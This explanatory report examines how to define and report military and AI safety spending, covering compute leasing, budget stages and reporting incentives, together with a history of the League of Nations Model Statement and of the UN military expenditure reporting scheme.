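# Defining Military and Safety-Relevant AI Spending for Reporting

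## What a reporting definition has to do

Governments publish figures for what they spend on their armed forces, and some AI companies publish figures for what they spend on computing power and research. A reporting definition determines which spending belongs in such a figure. For artificial intelligence, it has to cover both research and compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Compute is harder to classify because the same chips can be used on the same day to help a schoolchild with homework and to summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence agency.

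Suppose a defence ministry rents a quarter of a commercial AI data centre for one year. A private company built the centre for ordinary customers and still serves them from the rest of it. Ministry staff use their share to analyse drone images, run the payroll and process travel claims, and on some nights the chips sit idle. An honest official filling in a line headed "military spending on AI" could defend entering the whole rent, or only the part that matches the drone work. They could also defend adding a quarter of what the company spent on the building, since there would be nothing to rent without it, or entering nothing and filing the rent under office services.

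A similar case has already come up. In July 2026 Reuters, in *Musk's SpaceX in talks to supply the Pentagon with computing power*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US Defense Department was discussing access to SpaceX data centres for running AI models. The talks could still have failed at that point. By then, SpaceX had agreed to give Google access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had taken all the computing power of a SpaceX facility in Memphis. Other companies may also start leasing out computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was in talks to lease some to Anthropic.

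A reporting definition is easier to apply when the classified work is confined to particular facilities, because the definition can then go by location. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a commercial AI cloud that the two companies will run for US intelligence and defence customers inside data centres accredited for classified work. But location is a poor guide in general. *Armata SUA vrea centre de date AI în bazele militare*, a report by the Romanian outlet Capital, describes a US Army plan to lease land at nine bases to private builders of commercial data centres, which could be used for civilian work.

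### What the figure is for

What the official should enter depends on who will use the figure. Take first a treaty that caps military spending. Every item outside the definition is then somewhere to move money to. A ministry near its ceiling could stop buying servers and rent them, or ask a civilian ministry to rent them on its behalf. Negotiators of a cap therefore need a wide boundary, one that follows the military work whoever owns the chips or pays the bill. Some would want to argue about the other three quarters of the building too, since a government could requisition them in a war. (The League of Nations ran into the same trouble when it drew up its definition and list between the world wars.)

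A government that only wants to reassure its neighbours can use a less complete definition. States report their military expenditure each year through a voluntary United Nations scheme, which originally aimed to cut budgets but came to focus on building trust, according to *Military Expenditure*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A neighbour reading these reports mostly looks for sudden change, so leaving out data-centre rent every year does little harm. But if the ministry scraps its own servers and rents instead, a definition that covers only purchases makes spending appear to fall while military use of AI grows. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps the best-known independent database of military spending, works on a similar principle. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* gives priority to a uniform definition over time for each country,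 and warns that the data may be less suitable for close comparison between countries.

Members of parliament need a figure that covers all the money they voted, including rent, payroll and travel claims, because they answer for all of it. They have little reason to care about suppliers' own costs, such as what the landlord paid for concrete. They also need the figure broken down by type of spending. SIPRI argues that, unlike a single total, such a breakdown lets outsiders judge whether the money matches declared policy and spot signs of waste or corruption. Even within one government, the definition depends on who is using it. The Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, points out that the White House budget office and the Defense Department have different concepts of the "defense budget", and that Congress has another because its committees divide up the bills differently.

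If a company has pledged part of its computing power to safety research, an auditor has to know which jobs on the company's own chips were safety research. Which of its customers are government ministries matters much less. The definition therefore has to separate one computing job from another, and it has to be narrow, because each doubtful job counted as safety research makes the pledge look better kept.

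All four groups of readers see figures for inputs, either money or machines, and may mistake them for results. Perlo-Freeman and Sköns (2016), in *Snakes and ladders*, a history of the SIPRI data by two of the people who rebuilt it, explain that SIPRI has always treated military expenditure as an indicator of inputs rather than of military strength. SIPRI therefore counts military aid as spending by the donor, so if an ally paid the data-centre rent, the rent would belong in the ally's figure. An analyst measuring military strength would instead credit the ministry that uses the chips. Similarly, a company's safety spending measures effort, and a company that spends a large sum can still produce an unsafe model.

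### The parts of a reporting rule

A workable rule has seven parts. The data centre gives each of them something to do.

| Part | What it has to settle for the rented data centre |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The ministry, the landlord, or both |
| General definition | Whether the principle is "money the ministry spends" or "money spent for military purposes" |
| List of items | Whether rented computing capacity appears by name |
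| Rule for mixed items | What to do with chips that serve drone analysis and payroll alike |
| Unit | Money, hours of chip time, electrical power or arithmetic operations |
| Year and stage of payment | Where to put a contract that the ministry signs in December and pays from January |
| Check | Which invoices, accounts or electricity records an outsider can compare with the figure |

The general definition and the list each make up for a weakness in the other. Without a list, every unfamiliar purchase starts an argument about principle. But a list alone goes out of date. Drafters who had never seen a commercial cloud, for example, would have listed computers under equipment and left no line for renting them. SIPRI uses both, together with some named exclusions such as civil defence, but still calls its definition a guideline because many governments publish too little for anyone to apply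 it in full. Making a definition more precise doesn't help if the underlying accounts don't record the distinctions it draws.

The choice of who reports matters more for AI than for tanks. If a ministry reports what it spends on renting chips and the chips' owner reports its sales to the ministry, a careless reader will count the same money twice. The choice of unit determines whether the report includes nights when the chips sit idle. A spending figure includes them, because the ministry pays for the chips whether or not anyone uses them. A count of hours also includes them if the rule refers to reserved time, but a count of operations does not. For items with only partly military use, the drafter can include the whole cost, exclude it, or require apportionment, meaning that the ministry reports only the share that matches military use. Apportionment looks the fairest of the three but is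 the hardest to check, because someone has to verify the share.

### What AI money buys

Much of the money goes, directly or through rent, on specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs and cools them. People in the industry often describe a data centre by its electrical power, in megawatts, because power limits how many chips it can hold. Customers who rent are more likely to count chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour. Engineers measure the size of a computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Converting between these measures requires more information. For example, converting FLOP into money requires the chip's speed, the fraction of that speed the job achieves, and the price of a chip-hour.

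Staff and data cost money too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, sorted the 2025 expenses of three companies into compute for research and development, compute for other purposes, staff and the rest. Research compute was the largest item for all three, at roughly 42 per cent of expenses for Anthropic and, for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, 45 and 59 per cent. The Anthropic figure is based on press reports, and the Chinese companies' figures cover only part of the year.

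Research compute covers more than the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Developers also run small and medium-scale experiments, use existing models to generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies. Even so, if a rule required companies to report "the cost of training", one might report a tenth of its research compute spending while another, interpreting the phrase broadly, reported nearly all of it.

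Inference follows training and means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The ministry would rent chips mostly for inference, but for a commercial developer it can be the smaller part of compute spending. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it did not disclose how it decides the split. The same chips may serve customers one day and train a model the next. Any rule that separates research from service, or safety from everything else, therefore needs a record of what the chips were doing, which purchase records do not provide.

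Ownership does not help here either, because cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Microsoft and other cloud companies also sell access to those developers' models on machines that the developer may not control. Epoch AI reckons that whether it counts this capacity changes its estimate for a developer by around 10 to 25 per cent. A defence ministry that buys access to a model this way rents no chips and pays for a service with the compute bundled into the price.

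A definition that says only "AI compute" covers more than the computing power of the famous laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for more routine work, such as choosing advertisements.

### From request to payment

Public money passes through several stages, and people quote figures from all of them. In the United States the process starts with a request, the president's budget. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, describes it as the administration's proposed plan. A guide from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains the later stages. An authorisation act sets up or continues a programme, but for most defence spending it supplies no money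 by itself. An appropriation act then gives the agency budget authority, the legal power to commit funds up to an amount. The agency makes a commitment, called an obligation in American usage, when it signs something binding such as a contract. The outlay comes last, when the agency pays.

In a hypothetical example, a ministry requests 120 million for data-centre capacity. Parliament authorises 110 and appropriates 100. The ministry signs a multi-year contract with a ceiling of 300 and commits 90 of it at once. By the end of the first year it has paid 40, because the landlord connected the chips late. A journalist could report any of these six figures without making a factual error. If two governments had identical contracts and one reported 40 while the other reported 300, an analyst comparing them would wrongly conclude that the second was spending far more.

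Outlays are the safest basis for comparison because they show what a state actually paid in a year, but they come too late for parliament to object to the spending decision. In the United States, Congress votes on budget authority and not directly on outlays, according to the government's own budget volume. A treaty partner worried about a build-up would also rather know about the contract than the final invoice. A good form therefore collects figures for more than one stage and labels each. Without the labels, readers may compare old and new figures that come from different stages. SIPRI's figures for the most recent years, for example, come from adopted or revised budgets and often change later.

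A reporting definition needs a separate rule for assigning spending to years. The American fiscal year runs from October to September, so a payment in October 2026 belongs to fiscal year 2027. SIPRI converts most countries' financial years to calendar years by assuming that governments spend at an even rate. This assumption is reasonable for salaries but unreliable for a single large delivery of chips.

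Company spending goes through the same stages under other names. In Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, some of its committed compute spending falls before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, but the total is redacted. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two outside estimates, one more than 50 per cent larger than the other. MarketWatch added up potential spending on varying terms, while Reuters worked from an earlier confidential document and reported that about 80 per cent of its total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Neither estimate measures money already paid. A company's promise to fund safety work is likewise a commitment at best, and only later records of payments or chip-hours can show whether the company kept it.

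### Two opposite incentives

Governments tend to under-report military spending. A low figure reassures neighbours, helps a government stay under a treaty ceiling and avoids questions at home, and the easiest way to get one is to leave spending outside the defence budget. SIPRI's estimates of Chinese military spending are around 1.4 times the official defence budget in most years, because SIPRI adds items such as the paramilitary police and research funding from outside that budget. Some of this gap reflects a different definition rather than concealment, but readers of the official figure see a lower total either way. Rented AI capacity is easy to leave out in this way, because a state can pay for it through a civilian ministry or a shared government cloud contract without changing who uses the chips.

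Governments can also have an incentive to report a high figure, as when they belong to an alliance with a spending target. Altiorem's *Trends in world military expenditure series*, a short summary for investors, mentions governments that use reclassification to meet defence targets, though it gives no worked case. An official trying to meet such a target would have reason to count the whole data centre as defence spending.

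Companies usually have an incentive to report high safety spending, because it improves their standing with regulators, customers and their own staff. Much ordinary product work can also pass for safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both less likely to do harm and easier to sell. This argument rests on companies' motives, which can change with the audience. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in a document for investors. That is one commentator's reading of a prospectus, but shareholders do tend to dislike costs, so the same company could want to report a large safety figure to regulators and a small one to investors.

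Drafters can help counter these pressures by deciding who bears the burden of proof for a doubtful item. A military report includes the item unless the ministry justifies leaving it out, while a safety report excludes it unless the company justifies including it. The safety rule also suits reporting toward an alliance spending target, because the ministry is then trying to get more spending counted.

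A single expense can also belong in both kinds of report. Suppose the ministry uses some of its rented chips to test whether its drone software mistakes ambulances for trucks. The ministry is paying both to make a weapon work properly and to reduce civilian deaths. An official free to choose the column would report the cost as safety spending and leave it out of the military total. The rule can allow the cost to appear in both columns, as long as nobody adds the columns together.

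## The League of Nations definition and list, 1926 to 1933

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, made the most thorough early attempt to write a rule of this kind in Geneva between the world wars, while preparing a general disarmament conference. The conference's Preparatory Commission took up military spending in 1926 and 1927 and referred the details to several groups, including a new Committee of Experts on Budgetary Questions, which reported twice in 1927. Diplomats wanted two things from these experts: limitation, a ceiling on what each state could spend, and publicity, the League's word for compulsory disclosure.

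The Preparatory Commission's draft treaty, which governments received in January 1931, set ceilings on each state's total spending and on its land and naval weapons, and obliged states to publish the total and a breakdown of their weapons spending. The Commission had meanwhile recalled the budget experts and asked them how these rules could work when every country presented its budget differently. Their answer relied on a standard form, the Model Statement, and in March 1931 the League invited governments to try filling it in.

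Sixty states sent delegations to the Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments in 1932. That March its commission on defence spending appointed a Technical Committee, with members from twelve states, to find out whether the form was usable. All the major military powers had a seat, though the Soviet member took no part after July 1932 and the American was absent from then until the last week. A Conference resolution that July set out what the figures were for. It asked for a system that would ease the financial burden on the public and stop governments from offsetting agreed cuts by improving the weapons they could still keep. The committee reported its findings in the League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933).

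### A definition that needed a list

The committee's members decided to cover only spending that was "incontestably of a specifically military character", and they admitted that the line was partly arbitrary. They had started from the broadest idea of defence. A country at war draws on its factories, railways, banks and schools, so in one sense all spending that strengthens them is military. The members narrowed the definition because they could find no way to measure how much military value each of these had. They excluded spending that only added to war potential, the industrial and financial capacity that a state could turn to war, apart from a few cases such as purely strategic railways and subsidies to arms factories.

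The definition covers all spending that results from "the creation, maintenance and training, in time of peace" of land, sea and air forces, and from "measures immediately connected with preparations for national mobilisation". It also covers "formations organised on a military basis", meaning bodies outside the regular forces that the Conference would have to name. The words "in time of peace" base the figure on the cost of keeping standing forces. "Immediately connected" includes the cost of calling up extra men and holding their first issue of equipment, but excludes spending to strengthen the economy in general.

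The members thought this wording showed clearly what kind of treaty they had in mind. But they did not trust it to settle a signatory's obligations, and they predicted "endless disputes" over its interpretation if it stood alone. Two governments could, for example, disagree in good faith about whether a depot of spare lorries was "immediately connected" with mobilisation.

They therefore added a conventional list, which names the items that the parties agree to treat as military spending for the purposes of the treaty. Detailed instructions for filling in the form would come later. The list was open-ended because someone might invent a new class of weapon while the treaty was in force, and some countries might use other names for things already on it. The parties would go back to the definition for anything missing from the list.

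One member, Worbs, an official of the German finance ministry, thought the list was too ambitious because some large expenses could not be separated from war potential, so each state would end up deciding for itself whether to report them. The list did give states some discretion. It counted mapping and weather services, for example, only "in so far as" they worked for the armed forces, and each state had to work out that share and support it with documents.

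### The four heads

The list begins with the organisations whose costs count, including headquarters staffs, military attachés, recruiting offices, veterinary services, chaplains and prisons. It then groups their spending under four headings.

Personnel covers pay, half-pay, allowances and social insurance contributions for soldiers and civilian employees. It also covers food, clothing and medical care, stocks of these goods for wartime, and payments to private societies that helped the forces, such as rifle and pigeon-fanciers' clubs. Transport covers horses, forage, vehicles and fuel, and the post, telegraph, telephone and radio services that the forces bought from civilian providers. The buildings category covers fortifications, barracks, aerodromes and naval docks, the hire of land and buildings, and supplies of gas, water and electricity. War material covers the purchase, manufacture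 and repair of weapons, ammunition, warships, aircraft and equipment such as wireless sets and parachutes.

The committee also put the "cost of scientific research and experiment" under war material, in the same paragraph as the inspection of deliveries and subsidies for industrial mobilisation. Research therefore counted toward the total but had no line of its own. For the land forces, the Model Statement divided war material into arms and ammunition, engineering and other stores, and a remainder that a state could not divide. A government could double its weapons research and cut its purchases by the same amount, and a reader of the form would see no change. Since much military AI spending is research, a form on this pattern would count it without showing it separately.

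The ministry that rents a quarter of a data centre would also have had trouble choosing among the four heads. It could enter the rent, as hire, and the electricity under buildings. It could instead enter the whole contract under transport, as a communications service, or under war material, as equipment for its drones. The total would be the same each time, but a reader comparing the heads from year to year would see money move between them whenever an accountant classified the contract differently.

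Whether some items counted depended on whether the treaty was meant to limit spending or to publicize it. The committee wanted states to publish what they spent on ordinary service pensions, because the prospect of a pension helps recruitment, but to leave that spending out of any ceiling. A state that discharged soldiers to disarm would pay more pensions, so a ceiling that included them would have penalized it for complying. The committee excluded pensions for people injured in past wars from both. In some countries these pensions cost more than the armed forces did, and the members saw no connection between paying them and preparing for another war.

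States disagreed more sharply over emergency spending. The budget experts had suggested excluding the cost of using troops for flood or earthquake relief. Japan wanted to extend the exception to every case in which its forces protected the lives and property of its nationals. China, which Japan had invaded the year before, wanted to limit it to helping civilians within a country's own territory. The committee refused to let a state exclude such costs on its own authority, because a government rebuilding an arsenal after an earthquake might improve it. A state would have to report the expense in full and then prove that it had not increased its armaments before the expense could be deducted from the total.

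Even a simple heading could fail if governments understood it differently. The budget experts had asked for a separate table on the pay of reservists. The United States included its National Guard, while Britain left out its Territorial Army. Switzerland, which had no permanent troops, wondered whether to include its entire army. The United States also included about 20 million dollars for retired officers, arguing that they were always ready to be called up, although 33 of them had already been serving in 1865. France left out more than 940 generals in a reserve cadre because their pay was really a pension. The Technical Committee recommended abolishing the table.

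### From closed accounts to the Model Statement

Governments kept their national accounts in too many different ways for the accounts to serve as the report. Some defence costs were in the budgets of civil ministries, colonies or towns. Some ministries could also spend money they earned from selling scrap or old buildings, and accounts that showed only the net figure left this spending out. Adding it all up would have required knowing the administrative practices of every country, which the committee thought practically impossible for any supervisory body. It therefore asked each reporting state to add up its own spending and show how it reached the total.

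Each state would start with its closed accounts, the final record of what its government had paid in a financial year, and list every account that contained defence spending. It would then remove non-military spending, move spending to the right armed force, and add what other bodies had paid. A hypothetical example for the land forces uses the committee's template.

| Entry | Millions |
|---|---|
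| Payments in the war ministry's closed accounts | 500 |
| Less a civil mapping service that the ministry runs | −12 |
| Less air units on its books, which belong in the air table | −40 |
| Plus recruiting costs that the interior ministry paid | +6 |
| Plus spending from the ministry's own receipts | +9 |
| Plus payments by colonies for their garrisons | +7 |
| Total for the land forces | 470 |

Next the state would sort the 470 million into the lines of the Model Statement. An account item that covered only barracks would go entirely into the barracks line. An item that combined pay and food would have to be split between two lines, and the state would have to explain how it made the split. The committee accepted internal administrative records as a fairly good basis for splitting and considered estimates a weaker one. Finally the state would add up each line and enter only the totals.

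The reconciliation table recorded all these steps. It showed how national accounts, which often ran to hundreds of items, had been reduced to the Model Statement's 31 compulsory lines, spread over separate tables for the army, navy and air force. A reader could use it to trace a figure in the statement back to a published page, except where a government had split an item using internal papers.

A state that could not follow an instruction could ask for an agreed departure from the rules, which the committee called a derogation. It had to explain each derogation and keep to the same method for as long as the treaty lasted. The budget experts cared more that each state kept its method consistent over time than that all states used the same one, since they did not expect anyone to compare two countries' armaments by their spending.

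### Why the committee chose payments

The committee went through the stages of spending one by one to choose which stage the form should record, and it set two conditions. The stage had to come close in time to when the forces received the goods or services, so that limiting the money would limit the arms. It also had to appear regularly in accounts that outsiders could trust.

| Stage | Close to delivery? | In every state's published accounts? |
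|---|---|---|
| Parliament votes the money | No, sometimes years earlier | Published in budgets, but with a different legal meaning in each country |
| The ministry signs a contract or hires staff | No, large orders take three to five years | No |
| The state accepts the exact bill | Usually | No, very few states record it |
| The state issues a payment order | Usually | No, very few states record it |
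| The state pays | Usually, within customary time limits | Yes |

Only payment met both conditions. In the treaty, the members concluded, "to spend means to pay".

The choice had weaknesses, and the League of Nations committee dealt with several of them. A government could take delivery of guns this year and pay for them three years later. The committee therefore proposed that payments plus the value of arms received but not yet paid for should stay under the year's ceiling. A government could also use existing stores instead of buying new supplies. France had cut its vote for practice ammunition and other supplies by nearly 110 million francs because it had stocks, and Britain had saved £530,000 on clothing and other items in the same way. The committee decided not to count goods taken from store, because the state would otherwise report them twice, once when it bought them and again when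 it used them.

Payments also vary from year to year, since a warship or a large gun order can take several years and governments pay most of the money on delivery. Under a flat annual limit, governments would have demanded a ceiling high enough to cover their most expensive year. The budget experts therefore proposed limiting average spending over four years. Jacomet, the French army comptroller who had chaired the experts and was now the Technical Committee's rapporteur, suggested a stricter version in which a state's average spending since the start could never exceed the limit. With a limit of 100, a state could spend 90, 95, 110 and 105 in successive years, but not the same sums with the expensive years first. The committee thought it too early to recommend either formula.

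The most persistent weakness was delay. Of 33 states whose accounting periods the committee compared, 16 kept their books open after the year ended, some for as long as twelve months. Auditing took more time, and the auditors' reports came out 22 months after the end of the year in France, 24 in Portugal and 30 in Norway. The committee set a deadline of fourteen months and accepted that some audits would arrive later. To provide figures sooner, it suggested that states also send, soon after the year began, a Model Statement based on the budget as voted.

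### The test on real accounts

The committee tested the system by asking governments for their completed statements, accounts, budgets and reconciliation tables. Other delegations could comment in writing on each set of papers, and the state replied in writing before its delegate answered questions in person. Some governments answered 300 or 400 questions. The committee held about 130 plenary meetings between March 1932 and April 1933. It finished examining 19 states and partly examined ten more. Together these 29 states accounted for about 90 per cent of world defence spending.

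That coverage was uneven. Of the 29 states, 22 were European. The other 31 states at the Conference had sent incomplete papers or none, and 16 of them were in the Americas. France, Belgium and Romania, three of the 19 states with finished examinations, had not published audited accounts for several years and gave the committee certified manuscript statements instead.

In every country, most defence spending appeared under separate items in the defence ministries' accounts, and the amounts hidden in civil ministries or local budgets were small. The committee concluded that states could draw up a complete total and that outsiders could check it with a high degree of accuracy. The check relied on the accounts that governments had handed over, so it would not have detected a government paying for weapons outside its accounts.

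The parts of the total were much harder to check. Several countries had no separate air force, and Japan, the United States and the Irish Free State could show only some of their air spending separately. War material was even harder, because many state workshops made or repaired weapons alongside other goods, and their wages and overheads were scattered through the accounts, so most states had to use estimates. The committee thought separate accounts could solve part of the problem, but that where one depot handled everything, only a change in military organisation would help. Like air spending then, AI spending today runs through all the services, and few budgets were built around it, so an AI subtotal is likely to be far less reliable than the defence total that contains it.

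### The split of June 1933

Delegates discussed the findings in May 1933, and the League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) set out their positions on 3 June. They agreed unanimously that the states examined could report a complete total and that a system of publicity was possible at once, but they disagreed about limitation.

Eighteen delegations wanted the first disarmament treaty to include an immediate ceiling on total spending. They included France, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries. Germany, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Cuba wanted four or five years of publicity before governments reconsidered whether limitation was feasible. Japan accepted limitation in principle but also wanted the trial period. The United States thought publicity was the quickest practical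 way to find out whether limitation could work. India thought even a ceiling on the total was impossible for the time being. Britain had not finished studying the committee's report and reserved its opinion.

The six objected partly because currencies were unstable, but most of their detailed objections concerned accounts. Some countries divided their spending into so few items that outsiders could hardly check the figures. Others closed their books so late that the committee had to allow fourteen months, which put states that closed early at a disadvantage. Some states were as much as nineteen years behind. These practices came from national laws and administrative systems, and the six doubted that governments could change them quickly even if they wanted to. Worbs and the Italian member, Major-General Barberis, had already warned in the Technical Committee that final proof of compliance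 with a four-year average might take six or seven years.

Supporters of immediate limitation replied that a ceiling on the total did not need finely divided accounts, because the number of subdivisions mattered for publicity but did not affect the total's accuracy. They also argued that the deadline favoured no state, since checking would start for all of them fourteen months after the end of the year. On arrears, the French delegate promised to lay the accounts for the first treaty year before parliament within twelve months of its close, and the Belgian delegate made a similar promise. Supporters said that other states could accept the same duty in the treaty, and that every disarmament measure requires some reform at home.

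The answer on subdivisions was sound, and the committee's own test supported it. The answer on arrears was a promise about the future, after years of poor performance. The three states that had sent manuscript statements were all among the eighteen, so the strongest supporters of a ceiling included the states whose accounts needed the most improvement. Guatemala, also one of the eighteen, had sent no figures. But the papers from two of the six, Cuba and Hungary, were also incomplete, so poor bookkeeping does not explain which side each state took. A trial period of publicity would have shown whether states kept their promises, but it would have left spending without a ceiling in the meantime.

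### The draft on publicity alone

The Conference went ahead with the part on which everyone agreed. On 8 June 1933 its General Commission, the main negotiating body, decided that the first treaty would include publicity under international supervision and asked the Technical Committee to draft the articles. The League of Nations' *Instruments necessary for the Application of a System of Publicity* (1933) is dated 11 December. The members adopted it unanimously, but Worbs, the German member, had not attended since 14 October because Germany had left the Conference.

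The draft has fourteen articles, lettered A to N, followed by the conventional list, the forms and long instructions. Article A requires states to publish all defence spending, whoever pays and wherever the money comes from. Under the other articles, states report each year's figures in stages. For a financial year that matched the calendar year 1935, a state would have sent a statement of its estimates by the end of March 1935. By mid-October, and again by mid-April 1936, it would have reported how far later decisions had changed the authorised total. It would have sent the statement of actual payments, with closed accounts and reconciliation tables, by the end of February 1937.

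Dropping the ceiling allowed the drafters to relax some rules. States could now make their own deductions for the cost of earthquakes or colonial revolts, provided that they printed the amount in a note under the table. If the supervising commission disagreed with a government's figures, it would still publish them, with its own corrections attached. Article H, which was stricter, barred states from making their accounts less detailed in a way that hampered checking. It also required a state that had shown the Conference unpublished detail to publish at least as much in future, after a short transition. This would have stopped governments from disclosing detail only for the negotiations.

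The conventional list kept its four headings, and research stayed under war material. The drafters added air-defence equipment such as listening devices and artificial fog, and deliberately left out military museums and memorials. A correction sheet in February 1934 changed "chaplains" to "religious ministrations" and made clear that military bands included drum and bugle bands.

The General Commission adopted a resolution on the publicity of defence spending on 11 June 1934, according to the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1936). But the articles were meant to form part of a general disarmament convention, which the Conference never concluded, so they never bound any state. The League continued to publish its *Armaments Year-Book*, whose 1935 edition gave defence spending for 64 countries. Its compilers relied on what governments chose to publish, and no treaty required governments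 to show how their figures matched the list.

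## The United Nations, SIPRI and NATO definitions of military expenditure

The United Nations took up the League's problem after the General Assembly recommended, in December 1973, that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent from that year's level and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. Budgets appealed to disarmament experts because they cover everything an army does. A limit on the number of tanks leaves a government free to design better ones, but a spending cut can also hold back research, as an expert group argued in the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977).

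The proposal failed. The committee meant to distribute the savings never met because the nuclear powers disagreed about it. But experts had pointed out in 1974 that states would have to agree on what military spending includes before they could negotiate reductions, and the Assembly kept working on that question. In 1976, another group answered it with a definition and a form.

The 1976 experts defined military spending by its purpose, as spending on the research, production, upkeep and deployment of "current and future force potential intended for application mainly against external forces". They wanted the figure to reflect what the forces could do, now or later, so they generally left out spending on past activities. They included paramilitary forces, civil defence and military aid, though they were unsure about all three. They excluded stockpiles of strategic commodities and arms factories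 held in reserve, which the League's experts would have called war potential.

### The reporting matrix

The form was a matrix with types of cost down the side and branches of the forces across the top. A later panel of budget specialists from seven countries revised it and published the result in the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1980). The rows were grouped into three blocks: operating costs (pay, supplies, repairs, purchased services and rent), procurement and construction (with a line for each class of weapon and each kind of building), and research and development. The columns covered strategic nuclear forces, land, naval and air forces, other combat forces, central support, command, paramilitary forces, military aid and UN peacekeeping.

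The blocks also indicated when the spending would affect military capability. Operating costs affect what the forces can do today, procurement what they can do in a few years, and research what they can do in the long term. This improved on the League's Model Statement, which would not have shown a shift of money from weapons purchases to research.

The instructions also divided research by whether it was "connected with the creation of a concrete product such as a specific weapon system". Research with no such product in view went under basic and applied research, and most research that had one went under development, testing and evaluation. A ministry would therefore use the first line for paying a university to study why image-recognition models fail, and the second for paying a contractor to fit such a model to a particular missile. The instructions presented this split as something states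 "could" do, and invited comments from any that found it hard.

The panel admitted that the form's purposes conflicted. Showing military capability clearly required new categories and special detail, and checking the figures required a lot of detail that connected to other national statistics. Getting states to start reporting soon required traditional categories and little detail. The panel compromised, and anyone adding AI lines to a spending form today would face the same trade-off.

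### The test of 1980

The UN sent the form to all its members in 1979 and asked for actual outlays for the financial year closest to 1978. Fourteen states filled it in. Eight were in Western Europe, and the others were the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and Mexico. No Soviet-bloc state replied. France, Italy and Mexico gave budget plans for 1980 instead of outlays. Of the five permanent members whose budgets had prompted the exercise, only France and the United States sent figures, and both used their own categories for part of the form.

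The 14 states together reported about 176 billion dollars, which the panel put at 35 to 40 per cent of world military spending. The United States accounted for about 60 per cent of this. Most states could fill in the main headings, but the effort required varied widely. Norway called the task time-consuming and thought that changing the form to suit its own accounts would serve little purpose. France found the form too detailed. Sweden reported no great difficulty, though a Swedish defence official sat on the panel and Swedish experts had tried an earlier version in 1977.

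Research came to about 7 per cent of the reported total. Thirteen states gave a figure for it, but only about half of them split it into the two lines. The Netherlands gave a research total but also left the same money in its procurement lines "for technical reasons". Sweden feared that countries would use very different principles to identify basic research. The panel kept the two lines and asked states to suggest better definitions.

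The panel moved civil defence outside the total because West Germany and Sweden objected that it protects the population and adds nothing to military strength. It left paramilitary forces in, although countries reported them differently. Belgium and France reported spending on their gendarmeries, while West Germany reported nothing because it said its border guard had only police functions.

The panel concluded that the form was practical and needed no further testing. This was generous, because the 14 participating states were volunteers, mostly with open budgets, and the panel relied on their completed forms and comments. The League's committee, by contrast, had questioned governments about their published accounts for more than a year. The UN test showed that willing states could put figures in roughly the right boxes, but the states were mostly responsible for the accuracy of those figures.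 In December 1980 the General Assembly recommended that all members report every year by 30 April.

### From cutting budgets to building trust

In the 1980s the Disarmament Commission, a UN body open to all members, tried to agree on principles for freezing and reducing military budgets. Western states insisted on comparable, open figures before any negotiation, and the Warsaw Pact states refused. The Commission adopted a text only in 1989, and the effort went no further. According to a joint assessment by UNODA and SIPRI (United Nations, 2010), the General Assembly then stopped describing the military spending reports as a step toward reductions and began describing them as a way to build confidence, but kept the old matrix.

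The League's conference had also ended with a plan to publish military spending but not limit it, though its draft treaty would have required states to explain their figures. The UN scheme is voluntary, and the UN does not audit the reports.

Government experts reviewed the scheme in 2010 and 2011 and agreed on a common understanding of military expenditures as "all financial resources" that a state devotes to "the uses and functions of its military forces", reported as actual outlays in current prices and national currency. The 1976 experts had focused on the purpose of the spending, but the newer wording covers all of the military's activities, so an army's flood relief counts along with its tanks.

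States can now choose among four forms. The standardized form is based on the 1980 matrix and has a separate line for military pensions and no column for civil defence. The simplified form, added in 2002, has columns for land, naval, air and other forces and five rows for costs, one of them for research and development. The single-figure form gives only a total, and states without armed forces can send a nil report. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues explain how to complete the forms in *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report* (2022), which SIPRI wrote for officials.

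The guide prioritises participation over comparability. In its worked example, a ministry's budget combines research with procurement under "domestic development", so the official enters the whole sum under procurement and notes that it includes research. For a country whose defence budget runs to 59 pages, the guide recommends sending only the total. This advice is sensible for getting more reports, but a state can follow it exactly and report no separate figure for research.

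### Who reports

| Year or period | Reports |
|---|---|
| 1980 test | 14 |
| 1981–1990, yearly average | 23 |
| 1991–2000, yearly average | 32 |
| 2002, the highest year | 81 |
| 2001–2009, yearly average | 74 |
| Spending year 2020 | 43 |
| 2023 | 64 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 66 |

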